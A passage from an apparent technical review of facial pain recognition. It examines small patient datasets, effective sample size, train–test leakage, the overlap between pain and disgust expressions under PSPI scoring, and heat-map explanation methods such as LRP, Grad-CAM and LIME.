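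Even UNBC-McMaster contains less pain than its size suggests. More than 80% of its frames have a PSPI of 0. Only about 895 frames, or just under 2%, score 5 or more by the dataset's published counts, a smaller share than the 3% that Wang and colleagues give. Those frames amount to about 30 seconds of video at 30 frames a second, which is all the footage of strong pain expressions that a model trained on this dataset can learn from.

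Other datasets of real patients are about as small. *Intelligent Sight and Sound* (2022) describes a dataset of videos that 29 cancer patients recorded at home, and the dataset in *EMOPAIN Challenge 2020* (2020) covers 18 people with chronic low back pain and 22 healthy people. *Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos* (2026) uses iCOPEvid, which has 234 videos of 49 newborns. Of those videos, 175 are public.

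Recent releases have added little independent evidence. *ReMiX-MAE* (2026) introduces 72 videos of 36 outpatients with a chronic pain condition that involves the sympathetic nervous system. The labels are the patients' own ratings, and some patients were followed through treatment, so the same face can be compared over time. Many frames look close to neutral even though the patient reported substantial pain. *OpenAHBU*, released in November 2026, still trains its pain function on BioVid and MIntPAIN.

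### Why they stay small

Manual coding is slow, and research in care homes often requires a relative's consent and new filming for each study. Some of the footage is also unusable. Chen, Ansari and Wilkie (2017), in *Learning Pain from Action Unit Combinations*, used ten-minute videos of 43 people with lung cancer, filmed in their homes and cut into 1,290 segments of 20 seconds. Poor lighting and image quality reduced these to 1,164 that the software could process, and only about 600 were suitable for analysing pain.

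Privacy is harder to solve with money, because blurring a face to hide someone's identity also hides the expression researchers need to study. Taati and colleagues say that the Regina videos are private for ethical reasons, and *Pain in 3D* says the same of many clinical datasets. *Intelligent Sight and Sound* could not print even one patient's face. Even people who only pose expressions of pain may object to sharing their images. Of the 264 volunteers whose photographs Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues kept for their database, 24 allowed use in experiments but not online distribution.

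For the *SILVER-Pain Dataset* (2026), the team recorded younger and older people with thermal and depth cameras and extracted action units from ordinary video, but the open part of the dataset contains only wristband signals and the participants' pain ratings. The team also left out the action units because they considered them riskier to share, although a list of muscle movements contains no picture of anyone. Such lists would otherwise be a natural way to share training data for the second step of a two-step system.

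Private data also limit who can check an explanation. Testing whether a heat map is stable requires retraining the model on different patients. Outsiders cannot repeat even the original training if the model was trained on the Regina videos.

### What an extra frame is worth

Suppose researchers want to know how far patients lower their brows in pain, on average. The measurements will vary from person to person, and from moment to moment within each person. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. It is also the correlation between two measurements of the same person.

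With k people, m measurements of each, and a total variance of 1, the variance of the average is:

variance = ICC ÷ k + (1 − ICC) ÷ (k × m)

Filming each person for longer raises m, which shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks only if the researchers find more people. Since n independent measurements would give a variance of 1 ÷ n, the formula can be rearranged to show how many independent measurements the data are worth. This number is the effective sample size:

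effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Here n is the total number of measurements, k × m. If the ICC is 0, each frame counts as an independent measurement, and if it is 1, all of one person's frames together count as a single measurement.

UNBC-McMaster has an average of 1,936 frames per person. With an assumed ICC of 0.3, its 48,398 frames carry about as much information as 83 independent ones (48,398 ÷ (1 + 1,935 × 0.3)). This is almost exactly the upper limit for any amount of video from these patients, which is the number of people divided by the ICC (25 ÷ 0.3). Recording ten times as many frames per second would therefore add almost nothing, while adding another 25 patients would double the number of independent frames.

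The value of 0.3 is an assumption. The right value depends on what the researchers measure, so the next table gives the effective sample size for three values. Its last row covers a set of photographs of patients after surgery, one of the larger datasets in the review by Cascella and colleagues.

| Data | Observations | People | ICC 0.1 | ICC 0.3 | ICC 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster, frames | 48,398 | 25 | 249 | 83 | 50 |
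| UNBC-McMaster, videos | 200 | 25 | 118 | 65 | 44 |
| BioVid part A, clips | 8,700 | 87 | 798 | 283 | 172 |
| X-ITE, clips | 26,454 | 127 | 1,217 | 419 | 253 |
| Surgical patients, photographs | 3,411 | 503 | 2,161 | 1,247 | 877 |

At an ICC of 0.3, the photographs of surgical patients contain about fifteen times as much independent information as the UNBC-McMaster frames, although there are a fourteenth as many photographs. Counting UNBC-McMaster by frame instead of by video raises its effective sample size only from 65 to 83.

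Even 83 is probably too high, because the formula treats any two frames of a person as equally similar, while neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. However, the formula applies to averages across people, and some other questions are easier to answer. If a dataset shows each person both in pain and at rest, researchers can subtract the resting expression from the pained one, which removes a habitual frown. Repeated clips then give a good picture of how each person reacts, but not of whether those reactions are typical of other patients.

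A small group may also lack some reactions. If one patient in ten shows pain mainly by opening the mouth, a random group of 25 will include no such patient about 7% of the time, and a group of 12 will include none about 28% of the time. For a reaction found in one patient in twenty, the figures are 28% and 54%. If the training data include no such patients, no explanation method can reveal from those data that the mouth matters for them.

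### When one person is on both sides of the split

Randomly splitting continuous video by frame makes it easy for a model to recognise people instead of pain. If developers randomly assign 80% of frames to training, a test frame has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set. That neighbour nearly always has the same PSPI score, so the model can do well by finding the most similar training frame and repeating its label.

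Chen and colleagues warn that models trained directly on detailed image features may perform worse on another dataset, because those features also encode the person's identity and demographic group. This is one of their reasons for detecting action units first.

Measuring the inflation requires training the same kind of model under both splits. Rahman's brain-scan experiment did this, and accuracy fell sharply when the test people were new. There seems to be no such comparison for video of adults in pain, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The brain-scan drop can't be assumed to apply, because each person in that experiment had a single diagnosis, so recognising the person was enough to give the answer, whereas most people in pain datasets appear both with and without pain.

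*Intelligent Sight and Sound* may be an exception. It counts 13 patients under "no pain" and 16 under "pain", which add up to all 29, so each patient apparently belongs to only one class. Anything that identifies a patient, such as a lamp in the background, would then also reveal the label. A person-disjoint split prevents the model from scoring well this way, but the model can still learn chance differences between the two groups during training. If half of all people have a trait unrelated to pain, such as wearing glasses, its frequency in groups of 16 and 13 would differ by 30 percentage points or more in roughly one case in ten. A network can respond to thousands of such traits, and if it relied on glasses, a faithful heat map would mark them.

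Overlaps between the people in different parts of a dataset can also be hard to see. BioVid's part A has 87 people and its part B has 86, but the whole dataset has only 90, so at least 83 people are in both parts. Developers who combine the parts have to match people across them before splitting the data into training and test sets. In *PainNet*, no test patient appears in the training set, but the ten videos used for validation (checking the model during training) are chosen at random from that set, so they can show patients whose other videos the model is learning from. This doesn't inflate the final test result, though it may favour versions of the model that recognise individual patients.

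The newborn study reports that no baby appears in more than one of its training, validation and test sets. But these sets contain 158, 17 and 17 videos, a total of 192, and the public dataset has only 175, so the validation videos were probably also in the training set. The test set includes five pain videos, each of a different baby, so missing one lowers recall by 20 percentage points.

### A lead of one clip

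AI4Pain avoids the worst of these problems. Its *Data and Protocol* assigns 41 people to training, 12 to validation and 12 to testing. In the 2024 challenge, the organisers hid the test labels and let each team submit at most twice. The task is to classify each clip as no pain, low pain or high pain.

In July 2026, *ReFace* reported 56.00% accuracy on the people in the test set using video alone, the highest in its comparison. *Transformer with Leveraged Masked Autoencoder for video-based Pain Assessment* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had reported 55.00%, also using video alone. Another system had reached 55.69% by combining video with readings from a sensor that measures blood oxygen in the brain.

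The test set has 300 clips, 25 for each of 12 people. The accuracies that *ReFace* gives for its own models fit this number, because 49.67%, 54.00%, 55.67% and 56.00% correspond to 149, 162, 167 and 168 correct clips. The record model therefore classified three more clips correctly than Nguyen and colleagues' model, and about one more than the combined system.

How far could 56% be from the accuracy on new people? If all 300 clips were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 62%. With an ICC of 0.3, the clips are worth only 300 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.3), or about 37, and the interval is:

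56% ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 36.6) = 56% ± 16 percentage points

With an ICC of 0.3, the interval is roughly 40% to 72%. The ICC here measures how strongly getting one of a person's clips right predicts getting that person's other clips right, and 0.3 may be too high for this test because everyone contributes 12 clips of low pain and 12 of high pain. A model that always answered "high" for an expressive person and "low" for a stoic one would get 12 of 24 clips right for each of them, so its accuracy would hardly vary between people. With an ICC of 0.1, the interval is 46% to 66%. Published results for each of the 12 people would remove the need to guess the ICC.

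The figure of 56% also looks better than it is, because the three classes are unequal. A program that answered "low pain" for every clip would get 144 of 300 right, or 48%, compared with 33% if the classes were equal. The organisers' video system, listed under *baseline results*, scored 40.1%, which is worse than this constant answer. *ReFace* got 24 more clips right than the constant answer, but an ICC just over 0.04 would widen its interval enough to include 48%.

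The class mix also explains most of the drop in the accuracy of Nguyen and colleagues' model, from 79% on the validation people to 55% on the test people. About half of the validation clips show no pain, and the model recognised all of those, compared with 52% of low-pain and 63% of high-pain clips. With the same success rates and the test set's mix of classes, it would have scored about 59%. A change of 12 people could easily produce the remaining four-point difference.

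Its perfect score on painless clips is surprising, because mild pain often doesn't show on the face and should be easy to confuse with rest. The model may have detected some other difference between the resting stages and the stimulation, such as how people sat. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this, but a good explanation should reveal this kind of shortcut.

Comparing two models on the same clips can be more precise than comparing their separate intervals. Some clips are hard for every model, and counting only the clips on which the two models disagree excludes these. Suppose model A is right on 30 clips where B is wrong, and B is right on 2 where A is wrong. A is very probably better, even if their intervals overlap almost completely. The evidence is stronger if the disagreements are spread over several people.

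A paired comparison could help test *ReFace*'s central claim that dividing the face into quarters before processing improves the result. With the same frame sampling, the model classified 168 clips correctly using the divided face and 149 using the whole face. Whether that 19-clip difference is convincing depends on how often the two versions disagreed and on how many of the 12 people had their clips classified more accurately with the divided face. But no paired test could confirm *ReFace*'s three-clip lead over Nguyen and colleagues. Even in the most favourable case, where the two models disagreed on only three clips and *ReFace* was right on all of them, equally good models would have all three disagreements favour the same model a quarter of the time.

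The same numbers limit what *ReFace* can show about where signs of pain appear on the face. The bottom-left quarter of the picture scored 167 clips by itself, but this is weak evidence that the signs are concentrated there. Among the validation people, the best single quarter was the top left, which averaged 41.3% across accuracy, precision and F1, against 40.8% for the bottom left. That gap is much smaller than the fall in the four-quarter model's score, from 43.9% to 37.7%, when the only change was to sample every twentieth frame instead of every tenth.

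*ReFace* chose its final model from 36 configurations by their scores on only 12 people in the validation set, so the choice probably depended partly on luck. The people in the test set provided a fresh check on that choice, but they become less useful as more teams report scores on them. *ReFace* already had access to their released labels but used them only after choosing its model. The paper acknowledges the small groups and the lack of significance tests.

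The 2025 X-ITE Pain challenge is smaller than AI4Pain. Its *Data & Protocol* lists 26 people for training and 4 for testing. At an ICC of 0.3, clips from four people provide no more information than about 13 independent observations, however many clips each person contributes.

### Many studies of the same patients

Dozens of studies may not make up for small datasets. The 25 that Cascella and colleagues reviewed range from fewer than 30 participants to more than 500. They rarely report confidence intervals, and few tested their models on patients from elsewhere. Cascella and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate for telling pain from no pain and low for estimating how severe it is or for use with frail patients.

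The review's quality ratings should be read with some care. It lists the tool in all 25 studies as validated, including one from a pilot with 30 intensive-care patients, so "validated" can't mean tested on patients from outside the study. It also gives a low risk of bias to a study that used only UNBC-McMaster and BioVid, on the grounds that the datasets are robust.

Accuracy was much lower when a model was tested on another dataset. One model reached almost 99% accuracy on UNBC-McMaster but 78% on BioVid. Its errors rose from about one in 80 cases to more than one in five, although the review calls the BioVid result robust. New faces are only one possible cause, because BioVid also differs in the source of pain and the kind of label.

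The studies are not independent of each other either. At least ten of the 25 studies used UNBC-McMaster, so they trained or tested their models on the same 25 patients. If all ten models produced heat maps that highlight the brow, this would show that the finding doesn't depend on one network design. But it would be weak evidence that the brow matters as much in other patients, because any peculiarity of those 25 people could affect all ten models. The same finding from ten different hospitals would be much stronger evidence, even if each hospital had filmed only 25 people.

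## Telling pain from disgust and other expressions

A nursing home resident may screw up her face because her hip hurts, her soup tastes bad or a visitor has made her laugh. Most pain datasets include no disgust or laughter, so a model can score well on them by responding to any strong expression, and its heat maps could still highlight the brow and eyes.

### Movements that pain shares with emotions

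Disgust is probably the hardest expression to tell from pain. *Pain and Disgust* (Kunz, Peter and colleagues, 2013) summarises earlier studies in which disgusted people lowered their brows (AU4), narrowed their eyes (AU6 or AU7), wrinkled their noses (AU9), raised their upper lips (AU10) and opened their mouths (AU25 to AU27). All these movements are also signs of pain.

Happiness overlaps with pain around the eyes and mouth. A smile pulls up the corners of the lips (AU12) and often raises the cheeks (AU6), and some people make both movements when they are in pain. *Emotional mimicry signals pain empathy as evidenced by facial electromyography* cites an experiment in which 45 of 72 people pulled up their lip corners during pain from cold. It also cites a study in which all 8 actors portraying happiness made this movement, as did 3 of 8 portraying pain.

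Anger and fear can both lower the brow. Fear also tends to raise the upper eyelids (AU5), and sadness turns down the corners of the lips (AU15). Neither movement is typical of pain, so fear and sadness should be easier to rule out. There is much less evidence on physical effort, although a patient lifting a stiff arm may be straining as well as in pain. A company blog post, Noldus' *Saying Ouch Without Saying It*, lists concentration and frustration among the states that lower the brow, but it gives no measurements.

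People's ideas of these expressions overlap too. Tessier, Mazet and colleagues (2024), in *Facial representations of complex affective states combining pain and a negative emotion*, asked 28 adults to read short scenarios about pain, either alone or combined with anger, disgust, fear or sadness. The participants then adjusted an animated character's face to match each scenario and made the expression themselves. Pain, anger and disgust produced similar faces, while fear and sadness produced different ones. The experiment measured what people imagine rather than how faces react to pain, but observers who rate pain videos probably rely on similar ideas, so a model trained on their labels may confuse the same expressions.

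Pain and emotion can also occur together. Tessier and colleagues cite a study of patients with chronic jaw pain who showed one or more negative emotions along with pain during a painful examination. A model that has to choose between "pain" and "disgust" could not correctly label a patient who feels both.

### The same people in pain and in disgust

Kunz and colleagues compared pain and disgust in the same 60 healthy volunteers, whose average age was 23. Each volunteer received ten painful heat stimuli on the lower leg and ten milder ones that did not hurt. Each also looked at ten neutral pictures, ten disgusting pictures of things like excrement or mouldy toast, and ten disgusting pictures that also suggested pain, such as open wounds. The volunteers rated the heat and the purely disgusting pictures as about equally unpleasant and arousing, so a difference between the two expressions was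 unlikely to come from one experience being stronger.

FACS coders then analysed five seconds of video for each stimulus. The table shows how often the main movements occurred. Its last column, calculated from the first two, gives the chance that someone making the movement is in pain, assuming that pain and pure disgust are equally common.

| Movement | Painful heat | Pure disgust | Disgust with injuries | Chance of pain rather than pure disgust |
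|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered brow (AU4) | 24% | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| Narrowed eyes (AU6/7) | 52% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Wrinkled nose or raised lip (AU9/10) | 8% | 11% | 14% | 42% |
| Raised lip corners (AU12) | 17% | 21% | 6% | 45% |
| Open mouth (AU25/26/27) | 24% | 7% | 10% | 77% |

The volunteers lowered their brows far more often during painful heat than during harmless heat, so a lowered brow is good evidence of pain when the only alternative is a resting face. If the alternative is disgust, a lowered brow counts very slightly against pain. A red patch over the brow on a heat map can therefore have opposite meanings, depending on which expressions the developers included in the training data.

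Kunz and colleagues also compared the strength of each movement, combining how often it occurred with how intense it was. Brow lowering was weaker in pain than in disgust, and eye narrowing was stronger. Movements of the nose and upper lip did not differ significantly, which is surprising because psychologists regard them as the central sign of disgust. But these movements were rare. At a rate of 8%, 600 painful stimuli would produce only about 48 occurrences, and a group of 25 people would have produced about 20.

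Combinations of movements helped somewhat in telling pain from disgust. Nearly two thirds of facial responses to pain consisted of narrowed eyes, either alone or with a lowered brow. A lowered brow, alone or with a raised upper lip, was more typical of disgust. But narrowed eyes with a lowered brow was the most common combination in both states, so even a perfectly coded face can be ambiguous. The statistical test seems to have treated every clip as independent, although each volunteer contributed several, so the reported p-values overstate the evidence for these differences.

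The experiment did not test whether observers could tell the expressions apart. Kunz and colleagues cite other studies in which observers often confused pain with disgust but still did clearly better than chance. *Faces of clinical pain* (Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which brief training on the different forms a pain expression can take made observers better at distinguishing pain from disgust and from neutral faces.

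In the 2013 data, volunteers blinked about twice during each painful stimulus and about once during each disgusting picture. Some of this difference may come from looking at a picture, since the pain came from a heating plate. A model trained on these clips could separate pain from disgust largely by counting blinks, and might then fail on someone disgusted by a taste or a smell.

### Unpleasantness without pain

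A lowered brow may mainly show that something is unpleasant. Dirupo (2020), in *State-specific and supraordinal components of facial response to pain*, analysed videos of people reacting to painful and disgusting stimuli that were about equally unpleasant. A machine-learning model could predict from the face how unpleasant the pain was, but it also misclassified unpleasant disgust as pain. Models that relied heavily on the brow were especially prone to this error. A different algorithm that combined information from the eyes and mouth could distinguish pain from disgust.

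This fits the 2013 experiment, where eye and mouth movements were more frequent in pain than in disgust, but brow movements were not. It also fits several earlier studies, cited by Tessier and colleagues and Kunz and colleagues, in which narrowing of the eyes went with the intensity of the sensation, whereas lowering the brow and wrinkling the nose went with how unpleasant it was. Pain and disgust differ in sensation but can be equally unpleasant.

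The volunteers in the 2013 experiment narrowed their eyes in about a third of the disgust trials, much more often than while looking at neutral pictures, so the division is not clear-cut. Still, if a model's output depends mostly on the brow, it is safer to conclude that the patient finds something unpleasant than that the patient is in pain. A nurse would probably want to investigate in either case, but a painkiller is appropriate only for pain.

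### A disgusted face with a high pain score

The PSPI formula cannot distinguish pain from disgust, because no facial movement lowers the score. Suppose someone who is not in pain tastes sour milk, and a coder grades the face as AU4 = 2, AU7 = 2, AU9 = 4 and AU10 = 3, with the eyes open. The brow and eyelids add 2 points each. The nose adds 4, because only the larger of AU9 and AU10 counts. The open eyes add 0, so the score is 2 + 2 + 4 + 0 = 8 out of 16.

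That is well above the 5 points of the woman whose arm the carer lifted, so any cut-off that includes her also includes the person with the sour milk. Wang and colleagues' grouping would class both as "obvious pain". Happy expressions can also score as pain. A broad smile that raises the cheeks to an intensity of 4 gives a PSPI of 4, or "mild pain", and if the person laughs with closed eyes for more than half a second, the score rises to 5.

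A better action-unit detector would not prevent these errors. In the sour-milk case, a two-step system could detect every movement and add up the points correctly. Its explanation would faithfully list the reasons for its score, and a nurse who checked it against the face would find all the movements there.

Othman and colleagues report that Werner and colleagues recommend avoiding PSPI, partly because it labels many frames of disgust or happiness as painful in recordings that include emotions. The problem is less visible in a dataset like UNBC-McMaster, where patients only move their shoulders, but a model that learns PSPI from that dataset will still apply the formula on a ward where people also eat, talk and laugh.

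### No single pain face

Giving the eyes and mouth more weight in the formula would improve its results for some patients and worsen them for others, because people express pain in different ways.

In *The faces of pain*, Kunz and Lautenbacher (2014) tested whether these differences are purely individual or fall into recurring patterns, using cluster analysis to group people whose faces move in similar ways. Kunz and colleagues later repeated the analysis on videos of 126 patients with shoulder pain. These videos were filmed for the project that produced the UNBC-McMaster dataset, whose public version covers only 25 people. The table compares the two studies and adds the highest PSPI score each pattern could produce if no other part of the face moved.

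| Pattern | Experimental heat pain | Shoulder pain | Highest possible PSPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed eyes only | Not found | About 40% | 5 |
| Narrowed eyes, open mouth | 20–29% | About 20% | 5 |
| Narrowed eyes, wrinkled nose or raised lip | 37–53%, with lowered brow | About 20% | 10, or 15 with lowered brow |
| Narrowed eyes, lowered brow | 13–21% | About 10%, with closed eyes | 10, or 11 with closed eyes |
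| Raised eyebrows | Found | Not found | 0 |
| No visible response | 15–23% | About 10% | 0 |

The groups of shoulder patients did not differ significantly in how much pain they reported, but their PSPI scores could differ greatly. A model trained on PSPI would learn that patients who only narrow their eyes or open their mouths have mild pain, and its explanations would describe the patients who wrinkle their noses or lower their brows.

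A person's pattern is not fixed either. When the patients repeated the same arm movements after a 20-minute break, 39% of them fell into a different group. Knowing how a patient showed pain earlier is therefore useful, but it does not reliably predict how they will show it later the same day.

The groups are somewhat uncertain. Only 12 or 13 patients were in the group with lowered brows and closed eyes. The researchers also rescaled each person's movements to keep the analysis from separating expressive from inexpressive people. As a result, barely visible movements may have decided where some patients were placed. If the percentages are right, a random sample of 25 patients would include two or three with the lowered-brow, closed-eye pattern, hardly enough to train or test a model on it.

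Narrowed eyes appear in every pattern of shoulder pain except the one with no visible response. Kunz and colleagues therefore suggest looking for narrowed eyes first and then for other signs of pain. The 2019 systematic review of 37 studies supports this order, since narrowed eyes were the most frequent movement in pain. The other pain-related movements were too infrequent to indicate pain by themselves.

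Current software is poorly suited to following that advice. In the test by Lautenbacher and colleagues, FaceReader detected a much larger share of the lowered brows than of the tightened eyelids or raised cheeks. A two-step system built on FaceReader would be best at detecting lowered brows, which hardly separate pain from disgust, and would miss most instances of the movement around the eyes that all the visible patterns of shoulder pain share.

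The useful signs also vary between groups of patients. In *Decoding pain through facial expressions*, a study that included people with migraine, only 2 of 20 facial measurements differed overall between levels of pain. In the condition with the most pain, participants tightened their eyelids more and stretched their mouths less. An open mouth was the best sign of pain in the 2013 experiment, so a formula that relied on it could fail for people with a headache.

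In people with dementia, a single facial movement is weak evidence of severe pain. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* reports results from an electronic assessment tool used in practice. Raised cheeks were the most common movement in high-pain episodes, but the tool detected them in only 39.7% of those 1,712 episodes, and also in 24.3% of 20,482 episodes with low pain scores. By these figures, only about 12% of episodes with raised cheeks involved high pain, compared with about 8% of all episodes.

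Some people in pain show very little of it on their faces. All the shoulder patients reported at least some pain during the tests, including the one in ten whose faces did not visibly respond. But an inexpressive face does not always conceal pain. In *Anorexia Nervosa Dampens Subjective and Facial Pain Responsiveness*, patients with anorexia had much weaker facial responses to heat of 48°C than healthy volunteers, but they also felt less pain. If a patient cannot describe her pain, a still face could mean either that she feels little or that she shows little, and clinicians cannot tell which from any explanation of a model's output.

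### Training without a contrasting expression

A model trained only on pain and resting faces never has to learn what makes pain different from disgust. *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)* describes a database of neutral faces, posed pain and two kinds of real pain. The neutral faces had lower values in every comparison of facial movements, so a model could use almost any movement to tell pain from rest.

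Suppose developers train such a model, and its heat maps highlight the brow and eyes. The maps may be faithful, because the model does use those regions. They may also be stable, because the same movements would separate pain from rest in almost any group of patients. But they would not be valid for a resident grimacing at her lunch, because her brow and eyes would be moving for a reason other than pain. Nobody could tell this from the maps alone, because they would look the same if the model had learned to recognise pain.

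The simplest way to test whether a trained model mistakes other expressions for pain is to run it on clips of disgust, laughter and effort, and count how often it classifies them as pain. This needs no retraining or new explanation method, but it does need enough people. If a model raised no false alarms for 25 people showing disgust, it could still raise them for as much as 11% of the whole population, at 95% confidence.

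Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) note in *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* that pain databases often contain no other emotions for comparison. Of the datasets compared earlier, only BP4D includes them alongside pain. BioVid also has emotion recordings, but they are separate from the heat clips on which most developers train their models.

Psychologists have recorded both pain and disgust in experiments like those of Kunz and colleagues and Dirupo, but mostly to study expressions and not to create standard training data. The volunteers in the 2013 experiment were about 60 years younger than the people with severe dementia in the Regina dataset. Filming residents at mealtimes would provide more relevant faces, but they would be hard to label with certainty because a resident who dislikes the food may also be in pain.

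### Timing

Even if pain and disgust use the same muscles, the movements might differ in order and duration. Finzel and colleagues suggest, for example, that in pain the brow may begin to lower before the eyes close, with the two movements overlapping. A single PSPI score describes only one frame, so it cannot capture this timing.

Finzel and colleagues' own evidence comes from 37 sequences of pain and 93 of disgust. They trained one set of simple rules on the action units that occurred and another on how those units overlapped in time. The timing rules for pain shared no features with those for disgust, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that timing can separate the two states.

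This is weak support for using timing to tell pain from disgust. Rules based only on which action units occurred already classified all the sequences correctly, whereas the timing rules covered all the pain sequences but were only about 61% accurate for disgust. Two movements can be related in time in 13 ways, such as one starting before the other or both ending together, so the 45 pairs formed by ten action units have 585 possible relations, several times the number of sequences. With so many to choose from, timing rules for two small groups could easily differ by chance. Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not apply more generally.

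According to Tessier and colleagues, posed and spontaneous expressions generally use the same movements but develop differently over time. Othman and colleagues cite experiments in which software distinguished real from faked pain better than trained observers did. These findings suggest that the time course of an expression contains usable information, but they do not show that the same information would separate pain from disgust.

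The X-ITE results are harder to interpret, and none of the clips showed disgust. One of the two models that beat the human observers received the changing intensities of 17 action units. The same type of model did slightly worse than the observers when it received only three still images from each clip. But the more successful model had two other advantages, because it received action units instead of pixels and its training gave extra weight to clips with visible reactions. It also described each unit's course with 48 numbers, or 816 per clip, and had only 127 people from whom to learn which numbers mattered.

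### Context

People usually interpret a face knowing what has just happened. In *Parietofrontal Networks Mediate Contextual Influences in the Appraisal of Pain and Disgust*, Dirupo, Di Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed volunteers a sentence describing a situation before each expression of pain or disgust. The volunteers were more likely to classify the face in line with the sentence.

Context can also change the expression itself. In *Vicarious facilitation of facial responses to pain*, volunteers saw another person's face showing pain, sadness, happiness or no emotion before they received a heat stimulus. That face affected how strongly they lowered their brows, narrowed their eyes, and wrinkled their noses or raised their upper lips. The effect was modest, but it means a resident's expression might depend partly on the face of the carer lifting her arm.

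The case for software using context is strong in principle. A lowered brow and a wrinkled nose probably mean something different while a carer is lifting a resident's arm than while the resident is eating, and a system could take this into account if staff recorded the activity. But context could also bias its judgement of every face towards the expected answer, as it did with the volunteers. A model that has learned that arm movements usually hurt could report pain for a resident who is comfortable. If the nurse also expects the movement to hurt, she may take the score as independent confirmation when it partly repeats what she already knew. An explanation would have to show separately how much of the score came from the face and how much from the activity.

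## Producing and checking heat maps

A one-step system outputs a pain score without reasons, so developers need a second calculation to show which parts of the picture led to it. Several methods do this, and they can produce different maps of the same face from the same network. They also differ in what they calculate, so the meaning of a red patch over the brow depends on the method.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

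A neural network consists of many units arranged in layers. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last one produces the score. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum to the next layer, usually after changing negative sums to zero. Training sets the weights.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works through the same network backwards. It divides the score among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, give the basic rule, which in slightly different notation is:

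R_j = Σ_k [ (x_j × w_jk) ÷ (Σ_i x_i × w_ik) ] × R_k

Here x_j is the value of unit j, w_jk is the weight between unit j and unit k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance already assigned to unit k. The fraction is unit j's share of the total input to unit k.

Suppose a network has two inputs, one for how far the brow has dropped and one for how wide the mouth is open. Their values are 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.3 and 0.2. The brow contributes 0.6 and the mouth 0.2, so the score is 0.8. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score in proportion to these contributions, so the brow gets (0.6 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.6 and the mouth gets (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.2. The two values add up to the score, a property called conservation. A real network takes pixels as inputs and has many layers, but the arithmetic at each step is the same.

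Relevance can also be negative. If the mouth's weight were −0.2, the score would be 0.4, and LRP would give the brow 0.6 and the mouth −0.2. A typical map would colour the brow red and the mouth blue.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 0.8 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, which sum to only 0.1. The rule then assigns its two inputs relevances of 40 and −39.2. Developers can prevent such extreme values by adding a small number, ε, to the sum in the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the inputs receive 20 and −19.6, but these add up to 0.4, so half of the relevance is lost.

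Another version treats positive and negative contributions separately and multiplies them by two constants, α and β, that add up to 1. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (Arbabzadah et al., 2016) used α = 2 and β = −1 for photographs of faces. In the example with the negative mouth weight, those settings give the brow 0.8 and the mouth −0.4. With α = 1 and β = 0, the brow gets 0.4 and the mouth gets 0. The mouth is blue on the first map and missing from the second, although the network and the face are the same.

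In the master's thesis *Applying Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Deep Learning Networks to Decode Facial Expressions*, Weitz (2018) describes choosing these settings as trial and error. That is risky if developers keep the settings whose maps look most sensible, because they are then choosing maps that match what they already believe about pain.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient map shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score. In the first version of the two-input network, the gradient is 0.3 for the brow and 0.2 for the mouth, whatever the face looks like. LRP would give a completely smooth brow a relevance of 0 because the brow contributed nothing to the score, but the brow's gradient would still be 0.3.

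Grad-CAM, a widely used method, combines gradients with the network's own intermediate results. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of fairness in facial analysis, describes how it traces gradients back to the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a set of small grids, each of which records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by its average gradient, adds up the grids and changes negative values to zero:

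map = max(0, Σ_k a_k × A_k)

A_k is grid k, and a_k is its average gradient for the chosen class, such as "pain". Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph, which produces soft blobs instead of fine detail. Grad-CAM also removes negative values, so a map for "pain" cannot show which parts of the face counted against pain.

### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) does not need access to the network's internals. It divides the photograph into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and makes many copies with different patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy, then fits a simple formula that predicts the network's score from which patches were visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest values in that formula are the explanation.

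With only two patches there are four possible copies. The table gives invented scores for two different networks.

| Brow | Mouth | Score, network A | Score, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Visible | Grey | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grey | Visible | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For network A, the formula "0.3, plus 0.4 if the brow is visible, plus 0.1 if the mouth is visible" reproduces all four scores, so LIME correctly ranks the brow first. Network B needs only one of the two signs. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting formula of this kind gives the brow and the mouth 0.3 each, although greying out either one alone doesn't change the score. Such cases are likely with pain because several parts of the face tend to move together, and a network can often recognise pain without one of them.

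LIME is slow because it typically has to run the network more than 1,000 times per image, according to *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of age bias in facial expression recognition. The study's own maps use gradients, which need only one run, and it cites work in which gradient maps were usually more faithful than LIME. In Weitz's tests, LIME took about eight minutes per image and LRP took one to five seconds. At that speed, LIME would need about 20 hours for the 150 frames of a five-second clip. Faster computers would shorten this, but LIME would still need far more runs than the other methods.

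The patches also make it hard to compare patients. LIME draws them by colour and position, so their borders depend on skin tone, hair, make-up and lighting. A patch might contain only the brow in one person and the brow, an eyelid and part of the temple in another.

### A place without a movement

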